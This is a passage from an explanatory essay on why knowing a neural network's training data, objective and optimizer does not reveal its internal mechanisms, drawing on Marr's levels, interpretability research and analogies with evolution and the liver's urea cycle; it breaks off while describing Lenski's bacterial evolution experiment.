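# Why Knowing a Neural Network's Training Data, Objective and Optimizer Does Not Reveal Its Mechanisms

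## What a training recipe specifies and what counts as a mechanism

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Instead of choosing the weights by hand, engineers write a training procedure that starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the function does well at some task, such as guessing the next word of a text. The finished network may translate or write software. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A network's makers can have a complete written account of the procedure that produced it, but they have no comparable account of what happens inside the network between an input and an output.

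People disagree about how much a training recipe reveals about how a network works. Part of the disagreement is over what people mean by the recipe, by knowing how the network works, and by "knowing" a process.

### The parts of a recipe

The training recipe is everything that goes into training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) divide it into architecture, data, task and learning rule, and hold that nothing about the learning process is hidden. The architecture determines which operations the network performs, in what order, and where the weights enter. The data are the training examples. The task is expressed as an objective, also called the loss, which is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the examples. The learning rule consists of an optimizer, which changes the weights at each step, the starting weights,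 and settings such as step size.

Most optimizers are forms of gradient descent. Its simplest version is one line:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and θₜ is that list after t steps. L is the objective. The gradient, ∇L(θₜ), has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which L rises as that weight rises. The learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the step. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers L.

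A network with a single weight w, which turns an input x into the output wx, illustrates the rule. Suppose the data contain one example, with input 2 and desired output 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 4(2w − 6), which is −16. With η = 0.05, the update gives w = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3.

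Short descriptions of a recipe often give only the data, objective and optimizer, leaving out the architecture, the starting weights and the order of the data. The first two matter even in the toy case. If the architecture computes x + b instead of wx, training on the same example with the same loss gives b = 4, and x + 4 agrees with 3x only at x = 2. If it computes uvx, with two weights u and v, every pair whose product is 3 brings the loss to zero, and the starting weights determine which pair training reaches. The order of the data matters because large training runs compute each gradient on a small batch of examples, so the path of the weights depends on the order in which the examples appear.

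Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published a recipe of realistic size in *OPEN-1B*, for a language model with 1.61 billion weights. The architecture is a 24-layer transformer, the design behind most current language models. The data are about 450 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, educational pages, code and scientific text, and training used 400 billion of them. The objective is the error in predicting the next token, plus a small term that holds down the size of the network's raw scores. The optimizer is AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to adjust the step for each weight. The starting weights are drawn at random from a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The seed, a number that fixes the random choices, is 42 and determines both these draws and the order of the documents. The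 run took 80,957 steps. The recipe also has a rule to skip five updates whenever the gradient grows too large, which happened twice.

### Mechanisms, features and circuits

In the philosophy of science, a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, their causal interactions, and the organization through which they produce a phenomenon. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, apply this standard to language models and contrast it with mere re-description. The statements that a model predicts the next token or multiplies matrices are true of everything it does, so they do not explain any particular behaviour. Millière and Buckner argue that even a complete, correct formula for the network would not explain its behaviour in a specific context. To test a mechanistic explanation, one intervenes on a single part, holds the rest fixed,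 and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

A neural network's mechanism is the set of its parts, what each part represents, and how they interact to turn an input into an output. A neuron is a single unit whose activation (the number it produces) varies with the input, while the weights of a finished network stay fixed. Individual neurons are hard to treat as the parts because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are often directions in the space of all the activations in a layer and so spread over many neurons. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and that changing the activation change behaviour connected with that concept. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, recounts a well-known case that meets both requirements.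 Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in their model Claude that was active when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at a high value, the model brought up the bridge whether or not that made sense.

A circuit is a group of connected parts that carry out one identifiable computation. The parts may be features or larger components of the architecture, and information passes between them along the connections. One much-studied circuit consists of two attention heads, which are components of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again. The earlier head has added to each position some information about the word before it, so the position of "Curie" contains the information that "Marie" preceded it. At the second "Marie", the later head attends mostly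 to that position because the information there matches the current word, and this raises the probability the model assigns to "Curie" as the next word. This is the kind of explanation required, and a person can test it by disabling either head.

Such findings are rarely complete. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards refusing a request may be one of several structures involved in refusal. A circuit may also leave out other routes to the same output.

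### Three levels of analysis

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) gave the classic explanation of why a person can know one aspect of a machine well and still know very little about another. He distinguished three levels of analysis and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

At the level of the task, the register adds. Marr also asks why it adds rather than, say, multiplies. Addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition. The level of the algorithm covers how the register represents numbers and what procedure it applies to them. It might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry, or it might work in binary. The level of physical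 implementation covers the parts that carry out the procedure, such as gears, or wires and transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register using entirely different hardware.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, and each allows many choices. Someone who knows that the cash register adds prices and understands what its transistors do still doesn't know how it represents numbers.

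Knowing a network's training recipe does not reveal the algorithms and representations it learns. People write the objective, so the task is what they understand best about a language model, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend it as the starting point for reasoning about behaviour. The architecture specifies every multiplication and addition between input and output, though only training supplies the values of the weights. Between the task and this arithmetic are the algorithms and representations, which, in their account, the network learns without anyone having defined them beforehand.

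The word "algorithm" can be confusing here because gradient descent is also an algorithm, and a fully known one. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that some earlier writers applied Marr's levels to the learning process, with the learning rule at the middle level. That analysis is sound, but it describes the procedure that builds the network. Without studying the finished network's internals, we can describe its middle level only trivially, by saying that the representations are lists of numbers and the algorithm is the whole sequence of operations from input to output.

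| Level | Cash register | Training procedure | Finished language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Add the prices | Lower the objective | Predict the next token |
| Algorithm | Add columns from the right and carry | Gradient descent | Not stated in the recipe |
| Implementation | Gears or transistors | Training software and processors | Matrix arithmetic with the learned weights |

A training recipe specifies its task less completely than Marr's conditions specify addition. His conditions single out addition for all numbers, whereas an objective scores a network only on its training examples. Many functions can agree on those examples and differ elsewhere. For example, 3x and x + 4 are equal at x = 2 but at no other value.

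### Four senses of knowing the process

Someone who claims to know the process behind a network may mean that the training recipe determines the weights, that people can rerun the recipe, that they can derive the weights without running it, or that they can explain how the trained network works.

A training recipe determines the weights exactly only if it includes the order in which numbers are added. Computers round after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware. Differences this small can grow during training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports an experiment in which two training runs differed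 only in the starting value of one first-layer weight, and only by a single bit, the smallest change the number format allows. Relative to that change, the effect at the end of training was about 18 million times as large for the loss and 260 million times as large for accuracy.

Whether a run can be repeated depends on the same details. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a run with managed seeds and the right software settings will repeat on one platform, but generally not bit for bit on other hardware or software versions. Donaghy and colleagues made their model's training repeat exactly across machines by using the same order of summation and rounding convention on all of them, and by computing each random number directly from the seed and a position. Anyone can now replay a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published one, bit for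 bit. The whole run used 48 high-end processors for almost 28 days, which is too much for one ordinary computer to replay, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. Exact repeatability is also possible for larger models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is deterministic from end to end.

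Deriving the result means reaching it by reasoning that is shorter than the training run. This is possible for the one-weight network. Each update multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 0.6, so after t steps w = 3 − 2 × 0.6ᵗ, and a reader can calculate its value after a thousand steps without carrying out any of them. Nobody has a formula like that for a large language model. Simon and colleagues attribute this to complexity. Every part of the recipe can be inspected, but the parts interact nonlinearly across an enormous number of dimensions, and the data are hard to describe simply. As an everyday example, Gyges says there is no way to tell from reading the training code what poem the network will write.

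An explanation is an account of the mechanism, and at present producing one takes reverse engineering. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. People usually reverse engineer a machine when its maker keeps the design secret, but neural network developers do it to their own models.

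An example from Sharkey and colleagues shows that a recipe can determine a network's weights and let others reproduce them while doing little to explain how the network works. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. Anyone with the code, the data, the seed and a suitable machine could reproduce the network, but researchers understood its method only after analyzing the trained weights. The network used a Fourier transform, which in effect turns numbers into angles, so that adding two numbers becomes one rotation followed by another, and complete turns make no difference to the result. The recipe contains no reference to angles, and a second run with everything held fixed would have produced the same weights, which would have been no easier to interpret.

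Explaining a network is also a separate task from deriving it from its recipe. Nanda and colleagues explained their network without deriving it this way. A formula that gave all 1.61 billion final weights of the OPEN-1B model would save a month of computing, but its users would still have to find out what the weights do.

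## The argument that a known training process already explains the network

Several researchers doubt that people who know how a network was trained also need an account of its mechanism. Some hold that only the training process is simple enough for people to understand. Others think it is more useful to know why the network came out as it did, which they say the training process explains. Still others hold that people already know the mechanism because they built the network.

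### Compact code and incompressible weights

A program of fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) build on this difference in size in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, starting from the premise that people understand only what they can express compactly. The code of a learning system is compact enough for students to learn in courses and for engineers to adapt to new problems. The trained weights have no known compact description, and for tasks as rich as human vision there may not be one. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, the code that produces a network is all people can understand about it.

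Two board games illustrate the premise about the weights. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can never lose. For Go, Lillicrap and Kording count only reasonably probable games, with 800 moves and 100 options at each, and get 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰. Advice that eliminated half of these would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. People have long tried to distill Go into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, meaning that the rules left out of any short list of the most important ones still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

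Proponents of this argument think most of the information in a capable network comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so no shorter description can replace them. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects and a fair amount about each, and a system with similar abilities has to store similar information. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand.

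Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody they know grasps how such a network tells a cat from a dog, so they don't claim that the code reveals the mechanism. They allow that someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing it. Their conclusion is advice about where to look, which they extend to neuroscience by recommending that researchers study how brains learn before studying what the learned connections do.

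The premise about compactness is hard to apply because a short description of a network doesn't necessarily explain how it works. The blogger kripken mentions the chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Those rules fit on a page, so the complexity of its weights can't have come from a stock of facts about the world. In principle, the weights have a very short description, since the training code, the rules, the seed and the hardware's arithmetic conventions are together enough to regenerate them. But that description doesn't help anyone understand how AlphaZero chooses a move, because using it means repeating the whole computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but no easier to understand.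 The training code is a compact account of the training, but not necessarily of the trained network.

Some parts of a network may also have short descriptions even if the whole network does not. According to kripken, researchers have found that chess networks compute quantities that match human concepts, such as the values of the pieces or whether a player can capture the queen. A list of such findings would not meet Lillicrap and Kording's standard for a full description, because nobody could use it to play at the network's level. But each finding partly explains how the network evaluates a position, and none of them appears in the training code.

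### Blind fitting and the demand for rules

Lillicrap and Kording treat the missing description as a loss, but Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, think it was a mistake to expect one. In their view, both brains and artificial networks work by "direct fit", adjusting a vast number of connections to a vast number of examples until the fit is good, without searching for the rules that generated the examples. They compare this with evolution. Learning from many varied examples corresponds to producing many varied offspring, connections preserve what has worked as genes do, and the objective acts as natural selection. In both cases, small changes accumulate over many repetitions, and nothing in the process favours a result that people can interpret.

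Hasson and colleagues call artificial networks "glass boxes" because engineers specify the architecture, learning rule and objective, choose the examples, and can look up every weight. In their view, people still call these networks black boxes because they assume the networks must contain human-readable rules and are disappointed not to find them.

To illustrate direct fit, they trained a small network to predict the height of a sine wave from the position along it. The network had three layers of 300 units between input and output, and about 180,600 weights. Its training examples were 10,000 points at positions between −5 and 5. On new points within that range, it did as well as the true formula, but its predictions were poor from −15 to −5 and from 5 to 15. It had learned to fill the gaps between its examples, and anyone looking inside it for the sine function would at best find a by-product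 of the data.

Knowing how a network was trained can be enough to predict some of its failures. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, learned from 200 million images of 8 million people. Hasson and colleagues expect that the same network would have trouble with East Asian faces if it were trained without them. This prediction is useful before deployment and requires no study of the weights, but it doesn't explain how the network recognizes the faces it gets right.

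An experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2016), which Hasson and colleagues discuss, shows how much depends on the data. Two networks with the same architecture, learning rule and objective were trained on the same photographs, one with the correct labels and the other with labels that the researchers had shuffled at random. Both reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training photographs, but only the network with correct labels could classify new ones. The architecture, learning rule and objective therefore do not determine whether a network memorizes its examples or learns something general. This is also a problem for Lillicrap and Kording, since these are the parts of the recipe that they find easy to understand.

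Hasson and colleagues also warn that if a network seems to have learned a readable rule, the rule is probably a property of the training data and reveals little about the network. The network that learned modular addition by rotating angles doesn't fit this well. Its training data were an addition table, which is the same whichever of several methods is used to compute it, so the rotations were a fact about the network.

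### Constraints as explanations

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the psychologist and computer scientist Daniel Yamins treat mechanisms as one route to understanding a system and add another. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), they argue that a system is intelligible when people grasp how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it. These factors include its parts and the demands that shaped it. For a trained network, the demands come from the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. Cao and Yamins agree with critics that there is no short formula for the finished network. But if very few designs could have met the demands, anyone who knows the demands can say why the network has the design it has.

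Their main evidence comes from vision. Researchers trained deep networks to name the objects in photographs, without using brain recordings. The activity in successive layers of these networks predicted how neurons respond in successive areas of the monkey's visual system. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers paired with the wrong brain area predicted the responses less well. Cao and Yamins infer that recognizing objects is hard enough to push evolution and gradient descent towards similar solutions.

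They call the general idea the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer systems can perform it. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. If S(A) stands for the set of systems that solve A, this means that

S(A) ⊆ S(B).

For example, far more networks can tell two plain shapes apart on a gray background than can sort photographs into a thousand categories. Because many networks that look nothing like a brain can solve a simple task, Cao and Yamins recommend that experimenters start with the realistic task, or else use a network barely large enough for the simple one. A neuroscientist would normally study a simplified version of the task first.

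They acknowledge that the principle is a tautology. It compares the sizes of two sets without specifying either size, so the systems that solve a hard task may still be very different. The single-weight network from the previous section shows how a constraint can settle one question and leave another open. Given only the example that 2 should yield 6, both 3x and x + 4 fit. A further example, that 3 should yield 9, rules out x + 4. In the architecture uvx, however, the weights may be 1 and 3, 1.5 and 2, or any other pair whose product is 3. More examples of tripling cannot distinguish these pairs because they all compute the same function. More demanding data narrow down what a network computes. They may also narrow down how the network computes it, but showing this requires separate evidence.

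Cao and Yamins say their approach fails when several designs could have met a demand but history produced only one of them, or when different lineages arrived at different designs. In these cases the design is partly an accident, so the task doesn't explain it. Researchers have to compare the insides of different systems to find out whether this has happened, as the vision researchers did when they matched layers with brain areas. Constraints can explain why a mechanism is there once researchers have found it, but they are less useful for predicting what it will be.

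### Whether only the data are missing

The most direct claim that people already understand neural networks is recent. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, object to scientists who describe networks as mysterious or as black boxes. Their case has four premises:

1. People know the mechanistic structure of a network because they designed and built it.
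2. They know what the network is for.
3. They know the mathematical function that it has to approximate, which pairs inputs with target outputs.
4. All computational systems, from pendulums to databases, behave in ways people can't predict or control, so unpredictable behaviour doesn't show that experts lack understanding.

They conclude that calling networks mysterious rests on a mistake about the word "understanding" and helps to sell AI. In passages that kripken quotes, they compare each unit of a network to logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, and suggest that someone who understands one unit understands thousands. They write that the part people do not understand is the data that the network stores.

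In a reply from June 2026, kripken accepts most of this but argues that it omits the algorithm, the middle one of Marr's levels. A player trying to beat a chess program gets no help from knowing that it plays chess or how the computer's processor works. Knowing that the program looks only three moves ahead would help a great deal, because the player could then prepare a threat that takes four. The makers of a chess network supply positions and the right outputs for them, but they do not tell the network whether to calculate or how far ahead. The data don't determine this either, since a network trained on the games of someone who looks two moves ahead may learn to do the same, or may memorize those games and blunder in any other position.

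The comparison with logistic regression fails for a related reason. One unit can compute only a narrow range of functions, but a large enough network with at least one layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, and networks that run in a loop can in principle carry out any algorithm. These theorems establish only what some network could do, and as kripken admits, nobody knows how much of that range training reaches. Still, knowing how the units work leaves a very large number of possible algorithms, and someone has to find out which of them a given network uses.

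Guest and colleagues say that a network compresses its data, but there are many ways to compress data. A chess network might rate positions by adding up the pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. This drastically compresses the games it learned from, and it gives the same rating to any two positions with the same pieces. Another network could compress the same games differently and make different errors. So to know what a network has stored, we have to know how it compresses its data.

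It is true that people can understand a system and still find it hard to predict. Guest and colleagues mention the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. Its equations are simple, but its motion is hard to predict because tiny differences at the start grow quickly. For this example, kripken agrees that people understand the system. Researchers who say they don't understand a language model usually have a different difficulty. They can calculate the model's output from its weights and an input, but they can't say which internal steps led to that output rather than another, in terms a person could use to anticipate the next case.

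Part of the dispute is over the word "understand", as kripken also says. In one ordinary sense, people who know a system's purpose and how it was built do understand it. Guest and colleagues also make a good case against inferring from gaps in this knowledge that a network might be conscious. But "we designed and built them" is true of the architecture and the training code, not of the whole network.

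Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, distinguish an AI from the code that trains it in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers write readable code that adjusts the numbers in a network, and the AI consists of those numbers. When some engineers hear that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI, they take it to mean that nobody understands the training process, and they are naturally indignant. Another page on the site, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, contrasts these AIs with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could state the meaning of every number in it because they had put each one there for a purpose.

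The slogan for this difference is that networks are grown and not built, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi use almost those words. The slogan has a factual basis, since researchers have no idea how to choose good weights in advance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott likes the comparison with a gardener, who can choose the soil and water but can't direct the growth, but cautions that the metaphor doesn't indicate what people fail to understand. A literal statement does this better: engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but they don't always know why it can do other things, or how it does them.

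Language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce recorded which activations were strong when a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, made this error. Several of the strongest had also been active on text about the September 11 attacks, other dates, and Bible verses. In dates and verse numbers, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model answered correctly. Knowing that the training text contains dates and Bible verses makes this explanation plausible, but the same text also contains many decimal numbers. The researchers identified the interfering associations by examining the model's activations.

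Simon and colleagues, who see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity, hope for a theory of training that resembles the physics of gases. Lillicrap and Kording reject that comparison for brains because gas molecules are interchangeable and keep no long record of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and does keep such a record. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the theory Simon and colleagues want would mainly describe coarse statistics and deliberately leave out detail. Simon and colleagues expect it to relate to the study of individual mechanisms as physics relates to biology, with each helping the other.

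### How fully anyone knows the training process

All these arguments assume that somebody knows the full training process, but the public does not know it for many of the most widely used models. Trott observes that the makers of open models may publish the training data, ideally in the order it was used, whereas the details of closed models such as those behind ChatGPT are presumably known to OpenAI's employees, with different people knowing different parts. The "we" who built such a network are then a group inside a company, and perhaps none of them could describe the whole process. Outsiders may know little more than the general method.

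Some developers publish nearly everything about how their models were trained. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of sixteen language models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained all of them on public text in the same order and published 154 checkpoints for each, along with tools for reconstructing that order. The Allen Institute for AI has released the data, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models since 2024. Outsiders can establish which documents one of these models had processed by a certain training step, which they cannot do for a closed model. But to learn how a Pythia model completes a sentence, they still have to study its weights and activations.

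A person can also have access to the training data without knowing what they contain. OPEN-1B's training text comes to 300 billion words, at about three-quarters of a word per token, and a person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need almost 2,300 years to finish it. Computers can search the text and count things in it far faster, but they find only what somebody has thought to look for. Lillicrap and Kording make the same point about images, arguing that a person could have the contents and label of every training picture read out to them and still not understand the pictures as a whole. This also affects the argument of Guest and colleagues, who concede that people don't understand the data inside a network. If nobody can take in the training data, the training recipe is itself only partly understood.

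Training is also hard to repeat exactly because of rounding, unless developers take the kind of care that those of OPEN-1B and DeepSeek-V4 took. Without that care, the written recipe is compatible with many slightly different runs, and nobody can work out from the recipe which weights a particular run produced. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that experiments on neural networks are perfectly reproducible, which is fair for experiments on a finished network with fixed weights, as long as the software and hardware also stay the same.

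Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what the training recipe contains. When a language model learns to predict text, the text exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the optimizer changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The changed model then produces the next attempts. AlphaZero generated all of its training games this way. Developers of language models use related methods after the initial training. As Trott describes, they use human feedback and encourage the model to reason step by step on hard problems.

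Before such a run begins, the recipe contains the tasks, the scoring method and the starting model, but not the examples the model will learn from. Developers who want a complete record have to save those examples as the run produces them. Small errors also matter more here. If a rounding difference changes one move in a game of chess, the rest of the game may go differently, which may change what the network learns from it.

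The examples also depend on what the network is like at the time. A chess network that has started to look two moves ahead will play different games against itself than one that only counts pieces, and it will learn different things from them. Explaining the final network by its training data therefore requires explaining why earlier versions produced those data, which takes some knowledge of those versions' mechanisms.

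## Natural selection, the liver, and evolution whose history was recorded

Hasson and colleagues compare training with natural selection to explain why networks need not contain readable rules. The comparison also helps answer the claim that knowing how a network was trained is enough to explain it. Biologists have known since Darwin what kind of process produced the body's organs, but they had to do experiments to find out how each organ works. Darwin published his theory in 1859, but biologists had no good outline of how the liver makes urea until 1932.

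### The liver and the urea cycle

When an animal breaks down protein, its cells release ammonia, which is poisonous, especially to the brain. Animals that could not get rid of it died, so selection favoured inherited changes that helped to remove it. That is why the mammalian liver turns ammonia into urea, a much less harmful substance that leaves the body in urine.

This explanation leaves the chemistry open. Most bony fish release ammonia straight into the water through their gills, and birds produce uric acid, the white part of their droppings. Their ways of life explain some of the difference. A fish has plenty of water to dilute the toxic ammonia, while an embryo in a hard-shelled egg has to store its waste, and uric acid is safer to store because it barely dissolves. But someone who worked out from a mammal's way of life that it should make urea would still not know which reactions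 make it.

The biochemist Hans Krebs and his student Kurt Henseleit found the reactions by keeping thin slices of rat liver alive in a salt solution, adding one substance after another, and measuring how much urea the slices made. A little of the amino acid ornithine greatly increased the production of urea from ammonia, yet the slices did not use the ornithine up, so something in the liver had to be regenerating it. Biochemists already knew of a liver enzyme that splits another amino acid, arginine, into ornithine and urea. In 1932 Krebs and Henseleit proposed that the reactions form a cycle, with a third amino acid, citrulline, as an intermediate:

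ornithine + ammonia + carbon dioxide → citrulline + water

citrulline + ammonia → arginine + water

arginine + water → ornithine + urea

Ornithine, citrulline and arginine each appear once on the left and once on the right, so they cancel, which leaves

2 NH₃ + CO₂ → CO(NH₂)₂ + H₂O.

Later biochemists added steps and corrected the source of the nitrogen in the second reaction, which comes from the amino acid aspartate and not directly from ammonia. They also had to do this in the laboratory.

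Some children are born without one of the enzymes in the urea cycle, and ammonia builds up in their blood. Because doctors know the cycle's reactions, they can often tell which enzyme is missing by measuring the intermediates. A child who cannot carry out the step after citrulline, for example, has far too much citrulline. The evolutionary explanation is the same for all these disorders, so it cannot help doctors tell them apart.

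### Four questions about a trait

Evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the standard account of this difference in 1961. He asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started its migration on the night of 25 August. One answer is that warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, so selection gave them an inherited disposition to leave. Another is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air arrived that day. Mayr called causes in the bird's evolutionary past "ultimate" and causes in its body and surroundings "proximate". Both answers are correct, and a biologist who has one still needs the other.

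In 1963, Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, distinguished four questions about a behaviour: how it works, what it contributes to survival, how it develops during an individual's life, and how it evolved. These questions also apply to organs, and most apply to neural networks.

| Tinbergen's question | Mammalian liver | Trained network | Source of the answer for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
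| How does it work? | The urea cycle | Its mechanism | Study of the finished network |
| What is it good for? | Removing ammonia | Lowering the objective | The recipe, plus a test of the part in question |
| How does it develop in the individual? | Growth from the embryo's gut | Changes in the weights during training | Checkpoints |
| How did it evolve? | The enzymes descend from ones that made arginine | No exact counterpart; perhaps the developers' earlier recipes | Records of earlier models |

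A training recipe mainly explains what a network is good for, since the objective defines what training rewarded. It also specifies the rule by which the network develops, though seeing the development itself requires running that rule and saving checkpoints. It does not explain how the network works.

Knowing that training reduces error does not fully explain why a network has any particular part. The small transformer that adds by rotating angles learned to do so because this lowered its error, but a network that memorized the whole addition table would have memorized it for the same reason. To explain the rotations, a researcher first has to discover them and then show that they reduce the error. Some parts may do nothing useful, or may remain from an earlier stage of training, a possibility that the researcher Naomi Saphra takes from evolutionary biology.

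Biologists also debate how much they can learn in this way. Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, objects that this slogan omits the mechanistic basis of natural selection's trial-and-error learning. He asks how much the process that made a cell's biochemical circuits can reveal about their form and function. He looks for hypotheses in machine learning, where researchers can watch a comparable process produce a circuit.

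### How training differs from natural selection

Biologists reconstruct the history of the liver from living species and a few fossils. The developers of a network can save every checkpoint, repeat the run, or change one part of the setup and train again. If they suspect that a network handles dates well because of certain documents, they can retrain it without those documents and test whether it still does. They also have the objective in writing, while biologists have to infer what selection favoured and often disagree. Explanations of why a network has some ability are therefore much easier to test than explanations of why an animal has some organ.

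Gradient descent also changes a network more directly than selection changes a body. Selection affects which genomes become common, and a genome has to develop into a body before it can succeed or fail. The weights, by contrast, are part of the finished network. And each update depends on the network's internal state as well as its score. Consider again the network that computes uvx, trained to turn 2 into 6. With u = 1 and v = 1, it outputs 2 and its loss is 16. With u = 0.5 and v = 2, the output and the loss are the same, and a process that only compared scores would treat the two networks as equals. Their gradients differ, however. The loss is (2uv − 6)², so its rates of change are

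∂L/∂u = 4v(2uv − 6) and ∂L/∂v = 4u(2uv − 6).

In the first network both are −16. In the second they are −32 for u and −8 for v, so u moves four times as fast as v.

Someone with the weights and the training examples can therefore explain exactly why each weight changed at each step, which no biologist can do for a gene. But each explanation relates the change in one weight to the current values of the others, and does not describe what any group of weights computes. For OPEN-1B, a full list of these explanations, one for each weight at each step, would have about 130 trillion entries.

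Quintin Pope (2023) makes the best-known case against comparing AI training with evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He disputes the forecast that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of their training process, as human abilities leaped ahead of biological evolution. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes a single step. For most animals, death erases what the brain has learned. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of their learning through culture, knowledge accumulated roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution could accumulate it in genes. AI developers do not run a learning process for a billion steps, delete the result, and slightly adjust the design, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap.

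This objection is partly relevant to whether a training recipe explains a mechanism. Evolution shaped how the brain learns, and the brain then learned from experience, so evolution resembles a search for good training recipes more than it resembles gradient descent. Someone who knows only how selection works would still have to work out how the brain learns and then what it has learned, while someone who knows a training recipe would have to work out only what the network has learned. An argument from brains to networks would therefore lead us to underestimate how much the recipe explains. The liver is a better comparison because it does not learn the urea cycle from experience.

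Pope also regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs on different data, because people learn throughout their lives. He therefore rejects the idea that modern humans are a system trained in one environment and then used in another. His point matters much more for predicting whether a network will behave well in new situations than for finding out how it works.

His general rule is that a lesson from evolution applies to AI only if its cause is also present in AI training. The lesson from the liver meets this condition. Selection acted on whether animals got rid of ammonia, and several sets of reactions can do that. Similarly, an objective scores outputs, and many sets of weights can give the same outputs. Gradient descent does respond to the network's internals, as the two versions of uvx show, but training produces those internals, so someone who reads only the training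 recipe doesn't have them.

Pope is fairly confident about predicting a model's behaviour from how it is trained. He expects that a model trained to do something in one situation will do similar things in similar situations, and that replacing the optimizer Adam with a newer one would hardly affect how nice a language model is. Yet he also expects transformers and the convolutional networks used for images to contain different kinds of circuits. He values research on mechanisms partly as evidence about what gradient descent tends to produce. For example, he cites a study in which researchers disabled the attention heads that copied a name into a sentence, and other heads that did not normally appear to do this took over.

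### Bacteria that came to use citrate

Nobody recorded the evolution of the liver. To see whether such a record would reveal an organism's mechanisms, we can look at a long-running experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski, in which most of the evolutionary history was recorded. In 1988 Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. They were genetically identical except for a harmless marker in half of them. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how the populations are maintained. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold, or log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 doublings, until its food runs out. The bacteria do not exchange genes, and the flasks stay at 37 °C. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive.

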